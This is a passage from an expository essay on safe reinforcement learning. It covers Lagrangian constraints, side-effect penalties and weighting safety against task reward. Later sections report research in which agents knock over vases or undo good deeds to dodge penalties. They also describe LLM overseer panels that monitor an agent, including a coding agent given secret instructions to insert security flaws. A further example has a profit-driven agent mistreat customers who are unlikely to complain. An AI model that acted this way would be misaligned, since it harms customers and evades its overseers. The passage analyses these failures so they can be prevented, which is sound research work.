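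With λ = $50, supplying power costs $60 per MWh on the first day and $80 on the second, including carbon, for a total of $140,000. Subtracting 50 × 1,200 leaves $80,000, the cost of the best plan. A λ of $40 gives $78,000 and a λ of $60 gives $76,000, so the maximum is at λ = $50.

The earlier example that minimized cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 did have a gap. Its best value was 0.866, while the best that any multiplier could give was 0.5. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability would average 0.5 for both cos x and sin x, which would meet the limit on average and close the gap.

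The proof by Paternain and colleagues works for a similar reason. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Because the set of possible occupation measures is convex, the best return is a concave function of the limits, and for each choice of limits some multipliers give the same best return.

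They also show that the result nearly holds for neural networks. If a network can copy any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, but a more accurate network can make it as small as needed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best parameters.

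Knowing the best λ does not always reveal the best policy either, as the same four researchers showed two years later. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, and has a base, R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or go back to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

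Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability puts the agent in each place a third of the time, which is optimal. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions together. If λ₁ is above 1 and higher than λ₂, it stays in R1 forever. The correct multipliers are both 1, but every policy then earns the same reward, so they provide no information about what the agent should do.

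Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this problem to be common. For any fixed multipliers, some non-random policy is optimal, but tasks with constraints often require a random one. In those tasks, several policies must tie for optimal at the correct multipliers.

### Letting the multipliers change while the agent runs

Their solution keeps adjusting the multipliers after training. The multipliers become part of the agent's state, and the agent learns what to do for every combination of multipliers and original state. While the agent runs, an algorithm updates the multipliers as in constrained training. λ₁ rises whenever the agent has spent too little time in R1, so it records how far the agent is behind. When λ₁ passes 1 and is the higher of the two multipliers, the agent stays in R1 until λ₁ has fallen again.

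The agent solves the problem by switching between policies, none of which solves it alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The expected reward is also within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B is an upper bound on how far any reward can be from its requirement. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

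If the two-day pattern of gas prices repeated all year under an average cap of 1,200 tonnes per two-day period, a carbon price that adjusts in this way would hover around $50. The operator would burn gas on the cheap days and on about a third of the expensive ones. Emissions would exceed 1,200 tonnes in some periods and fall below that in others.

### Limits that hold in every run

A limit on an expected total, like Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, allows single runs to exceed it. Suppose the operator can run only one plant per day and the two-day cap is 1,200 tonnes. Burning gas on the first day, and again on the second with probability one third, costs $80,000 and emits 1,200 tonnes on average, but two times out of three, emissions are 1,400 tonnes. An operator who must obey the cap every time has to burn gas on both days, for $100,000. The cheaper policy is optimal in an ordinary constrained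 Markov decision process, even though it usually exceeds the legal cap.

Some researchers therefore include the accumulated cost in the state and penalize the agent when it exceeds the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes this approach, which can also limit the probability of a violation or the average cost in the worst cases. Others, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), replace the reward with minus infinity after a violation to keep the agent within the limit in practically every run. That paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove how much reward the agent loses while learning.

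These methods bring back a penalty, but the agent now has the information it needs to avoid that penalty. In the two-day example, an operator who has burned coal on the first day knows that even burning gas on the second will take the total to 1,400 tonnes.

### Whether one reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further and proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence and its abilities. They wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of goals as well as attitudes to risk. They considered methods designed for several goals to be specialized solutions that don't usually generalize.

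Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that vector rewards are the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. Their strongest argument is that a weighted sum misses Pareto-optimal points where the trade-off curve bends inward, and that no single number can represent strict priorities, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in profit. They add that an agent trained on one total has no basis for adapting when the relative importance of the goals changes.

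The argument about dents applies only to users who care about single runs or reject random policies, since the average returns of random policies have no dents. Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker. They argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on the state, including how hungry the animal is.

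*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) later addressed the dispute mathematically. It showed that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action. It also gave efficient algorithms that check whether a task can be expressed this way and, if so, construct the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one Markov reward can replace several and still rank all policies in the same order only if that order comes from a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, therefore, no single reward can express strict priorities, maximizing the worst result, or a requirement that one return reach a threshold before another matters.

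The result applies only when the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if only the best policy matters, then for any policy that is not random and depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy the best. Suppose a submarine owner wants at least 50 units of treasure on each dive and, beyond that, as few steps as possible. The designer could award 100 points for the treasure worth 50, nothing for the others and −1 for each step. The policy that earns the most points would then do what the owner wants.

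But the designer had to know the answer already. The reward also ranks the other policies badly, giving −19 for reaching the treasure worth 124 and −1 for the treasure worth 1, although only the first meets the owner's requirement. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task. This is a good reason in robotics but less relevant in a problem with 60 positions.

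*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the hypothesis assumes, without confirming or rejecting it. The paper starts with preferences over histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and over random mixtures of histories. If those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, each history has a utility, and a rational user maximizes average utility. The reward for each step can then be how much that step raises the utility of the history so far.

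Such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward: adding the same first step to two possible futures must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The preferences of the owner with the 15-step battery violate this axiom, because one wasted step before a 14-step trip does no harm, but a second makes the trip worthless. The designer can solve this by including a clock in the state and awarding 1 point for bringing back at least 40 units by step 15. Adding information to the state also resolves much of the disagreement about attitudes to risk, because a reward can reflect risk aversion once the agent keeps track of its running total.

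No amount of memory helps if the preferences violate the standard axioms. One of them, independence, implies that a random choice between two options can't be better than both. A user who applies the battery and treasure limits to averages rejects both the nearest and the farthest treasure but accepts a coin flip between them. A limit on expected emissions has the same effect. With one plant per day and a 1,200-tonne cap, the random policy is preferable to both plans it mixes, since one breaks the cap and the other costs $20,000 more.

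Strict priorities violate another axiom, continuity, which requires a break-even point. If safety always comes first, no increase in profit can make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident. People who claim to have such priorities rarely act on them consistently, but no single reward can represent the priorities they claim.

A user who cares about averages often does so because the agent will act many times. The designer can then treat the whole series as one run. For example, a company that has to keep a year's emissions under a limit can include its emissions so far in the state and base the reward on the year's result. Its preferences then satisfy the axioms, so one reward is enough in principle, although the agent has to plan over a much longer period with many more states.

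## Agents penalized for side effects

A designer who puts several goals into one reward still has to think of them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because a detour takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possibility in advance.

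Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of negative side effects. They expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them. One response is therefore to penalize change in general:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation,

where the deviation measures how much the agent has changed the world. The designer has to choose both λ and a way to measure change.

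A strict constraint would remove the need for a penalty weight λ, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider it too rigid as a general rule. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state could never break eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs if the reward is large enough, and still avoid breaking a vase just to save a few steps.

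### Choosing a baseline

To measure change, the designer needs a baseline state to compare the present one with. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, can give the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can't restore the starting state, so it receives a penalty for something it didn't do. The agent can take the dish off the belt on the way to its goal without any extra steps, so even a tiny λ makes interfering the better plan.

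A second option is to compare the world with what it would be like now if the agent had done nothing from the start. In another gridworld, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

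Krakovna and colleagues recommend a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which earlier work on attainable utility had used. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the most recent step. Each change counts only once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a good deed. Some effects are delayed, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later. To detect them, the method predicts how the world would develop from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent stayed idle, and compares the two futures.

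Doing nothing can be harmful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box.

### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases at once costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

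deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching s from x under the best policy. Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach, so it penalizes even reversible changes. Because of the maximum with zero, only decreases in reachability add to the penalty.

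Suppose an agent can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each of which is intact or broken. That makes 20 states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one, it can never return to the ten states in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 10/20 = 0.5. Breaking both puts 15 states out of reach, for a deviation of 0.75, so the second vase adds only half as much as the first. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last one would add about 0.001, although its owner may value it as much as the others.

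The weight also has to fit the task. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, and walking through a vase saves 6 steps but causes a deviation of 0.5. The agent goes around the vase if λ is above 12. If breaking eggs also causes a deviation of 0.5 and the omelette earns 50 points, the agent makes it as long as λ is below 100. Any λ between 12 and 100 gives the right behavior in both cases. But if the vase blocks a shortcut that saves 60 steps, λ must be above 120 to protect it, and the agent no longer makes the omelette. So a single λ works only if the side effects people mind bring the agent less reward than the ones they accept.

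Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in their gridworlds. With relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the agent avoided the three failures they tested for: interfering with others, undoing the good it had done, and ignoring the size of the damage. They call avoiding these failures a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, since there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

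### Attainable utility preservation

Two states can be equally reachable and still differ in what an agent can achieve from them. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli therefore compare abilities instead of states in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Besides the task reward, the designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing (a₀):

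penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent then maximizes

task reward − λ × penalty/scale.

One choice of scale for positive rewards is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, a₀). If the penalty is divided by this sum, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 10 does not change it.

In a constructed example, an agent has three auxiliary goals, whose values are 10, 10 and 5 if it does nothing. The scale is their sum, 25. Walking through a vase changes the values to 10, 4 and 5, for a scaled penalty of 6/25 = 0.24. Walking around it changes them to 9, 10 and 6, for a scaled penalty of 2/25 = 0.08. For simplicity, the table treats each route as a single action.

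| Action | Task reward | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.52 | −1.88 |
| Around the vase | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.6 and stops working if λ is above about 11. The penalty for going around includes the rise from 5 to 6 in the last auxiliary value. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts such gains, so it discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need for the task.

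The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals made agents in gridworlds cautious but still effective. An action that destroys something tends to affect many goals at once, so a random sample of goals can reveal it. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every object the agent should leave intact, but still has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) criticizes the method for offering no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety.

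### Three ways to combine task and safety

The BreakableBottles task shows that this choice can be hard even in a tiny world. The agent must pick up bottles at one end of a row of five squares and deliver two of them to the other end. It can carry both at once, but then on each of the three squares in between it has a 10% chance of dropping one, which breaks. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 25 per delivered bottle. A separate safety reward registers bottles on the floor.

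Carrying one bottle at a time is safe but takes eight more moves than carrying both, which leads to a broken bottle 27% of the time. The researchers judge the agent by a final score it never observes, which subtracts 50 points for each broken bottle. On average, carrying both loses about 14 points to breakage and 2 points to extra trips, so it is better to make the eight extra moves.

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) compared several ways to combine an agent's predicted returns for task and safety. The simplest is to add them. A second method, from Peter Vamplew and colleagues, first sets a safety threshold. The agent treats all actions that meet the threshold as equally safe and picks the one with the highest task return. If no action meets it, the agent picks the safest.

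The third, which Smith and colleagues named SFELLA, applies a curved function to each return before adding them:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive;
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses quickly count for more. In this constructed example, the safety threshold is −0.1:

| Action | Task | Safety | Plain sum | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.40 |
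| Slightly risky | 100 | −0.5 | 99.5 | 3.97 |
| Risky | 200 | −2 | 198 | −1.09 |

An agent that adds the returns takes the risky action, an agent with a threshold takes the careful action, and an agent with SFELLA takes the slightly risky action. The SFELLA agent accepts a small loss of safety for a large gain but refuses a bigger loss.

The result still depends on units. If the designer measured safety on a scale ten times as large, SFELLA would choose the careful action, and on a scale a tenth as large it would choose the risky one. The scale of the safety reward has much the same effect as an explicit λ, which the function lacks. In a forum post about their work, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert say that setting some relative scale between objectives is "unavoidable".

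### What happened when the scale changed

Smith and colleagues tested this by multiplying the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. For the plain sum, this factor is the penalty weight. The table shows average final scores over 5,000 rounds of training for BreakableBottles and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push leaves the box stuck in a corner.

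| Safety reward × | Bottles: sum | Bottles: threshold | Bottles: SFELLA | Sokoban: sum | Sokoban: threshold | Sokoban: SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.38 | −14.98 | −14.97 | −14.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.88 | −14.99 | −14.95 | −14.98 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| 10 | 5.61 | −0.22 | 4.44 | −14.95 | 10.72 | 10.92 |
| 100 | 6.05 | −0.48 | −3.49 | 10.86 | 10.49 | 3.76 |

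At the original scale, SFELLA did best with the bottles, but only the threshold method did well in Sokoban. The plain sum did badly in both because its weight of 1 was too low, and it did well in both when the weight was 100. At the original scale, for which the threshold had been tuned, the sum with a weight of 100 also scored slightly higher than the threshold method on the two remaining tasks, one with unbreakable bottles and one with doors to close.

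However, this comparison favors the plain sum. The final score is itself a weighted combination in which one unit of safety counts for 10 to 50 units of the task, so a sum with a suitable weight should do well. The experiment shows that a badly chosen weight hurts the score, but it doesn't test goals that a weighted sum can't express.

An advantage of the threshold method is that it works at any scale of the task reward. When Smith and colleagues varied that scale by a factor of 10,000, the method's Sokoban score stayed between 10.76 and 10.88, while SFELLA's ranged from 10.86 to −11.05. But the threshold has to match the scale of the safety reward. When that reward was ten times smaller, the method failed in Sokoban, presumably because the safety reward for a stuck box no longer fell below the threshold.

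The threshold method also learned slowly with the breakable bottles. An agent already carrying two bottles can't finish without risking a drop, so it may stop moving. This happened mainly while the agents were still exploring. After training, the threshold method and the best of the new functions scored nearly the same. SFELLA's advantage was therefore that it made fewer mistakes during learning, which matters most for agents that learn in the real world.

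Part of that advantage came from the function's smoothness. When Smith and colleagues rounded the predicted safety returns to whole numbers, SFELLA's score with the breakable bottles fell from 6.54 to 4.08. The advantage also disappeared when they applied SFELLA to the reward at each step instead of the predicted returns. In the task with doors, the agent then did much worse than with a threshold.

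### Adjusting the weight while the agent runs

Overman and Bayati avoid a fixed weight by adapting attainable utility preservation to agents that run on language models. They replace auxiliary returns with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The main model rates each possible action for usefulness, and each overseer scores it. The penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the overseer's score for the action and its score for a cautious fallback action. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

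After each action, the algorithm observes a loss between 0 and 1 that measures the harm done, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

The user chooses α, the average loss they will accept. The rule for updating λ is nearly the one used to adjust a Lagrange multiplier. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore offset the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the share of harmful actions near 10%.

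Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over T steps exceeds α by at most

((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the excess is at most 11 percentage points over 100 steps and 1.1 points over 1,000. The guarantee holds in any situation the agent meets, but it requires a fallback that is always harmless.

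They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing. The loss counted only violations that the agent could have avoided. The table shows averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps:

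| Setting | Violations | Highest λ reached | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. At α = 0.15, the agent committed far fewer violations than it did without a penalty and earned about the same reward. Overman and Bayati also applied the method to a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert security flaws, and the share of harmful results stayed near the chosen target.

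The user still has to choose α, and λ rises only after harm has occurred. The formula also counts differences in both directions, so it penalizes an action that the overseers consider more honest than the fallback. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is a poor defense against rare catastrophes, and that reliable evidence of harm often arrives late or not at all.

### Fines as prices

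Evidence of harm is even harder to get when the victims have to report it. Holtman imagines a company that uses a reinforcement-learning agent to deal with customers through a website and rewards it for profit. Mistreated customers may complain to a regulator, which can fine the company. Since fines reduce profit, the agent treats them as a cost and learns to predict them. It gives correct but expensive service to customers who are likely to complain and mistreats the rest.

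Suppose mistreating a customer saves $10 and the fine for each proven case is $1,000. If a customer has a 5% chance of getting the company fined, the expected fine is $50, so the agent treats that customer correctly. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected fine is $5, which is less than the $10 saved, so the agent has an incentive to mistreat the customer.

The designer could multiply every fine by 100 in the agent's reward. The expected cost of mistreating the second customer then rises to $500, so the agent treats both correctly. But a customer who barely knows that the regulator exists might have only a 0.005% chance of getting the company fined. Mistreating that customer has an expected cost of $5, so the agent still does it. Holtman concludes that larger fines make the agent more cautious, but arguably align it better only if all mistreated customers are equally likely to complain.

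He also suggests leaving fines out of the reward, or removing the regulator from the agent's predictive model. The agent then has little reason to treat customers differently according to how likely they are to complain. In the example, though, it would save $10 by mistreating every one of them, so customers would need some other protection.

Holtman also describes a system that removes illegal actions before the agent compares profits, much as a company's legal department can veto a plan. For example, the system could rule out showing gambling advertisements to children, however profitable they are. This blocks actions instead of penalizing them, but it covers only illegal actions that the software recognizes.

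He considers it safer to penalize the mistreatment itself, using a measure that the people affected have agreed on. A penalty of $20 per mistreated customer would protect everyone in the example, including those who never complain. The weight still matters, since a penalty of $5 would protect nobody. The company also has to detect mistreatment without relying on complaints, or the agent will learn which cases go unnoticed.
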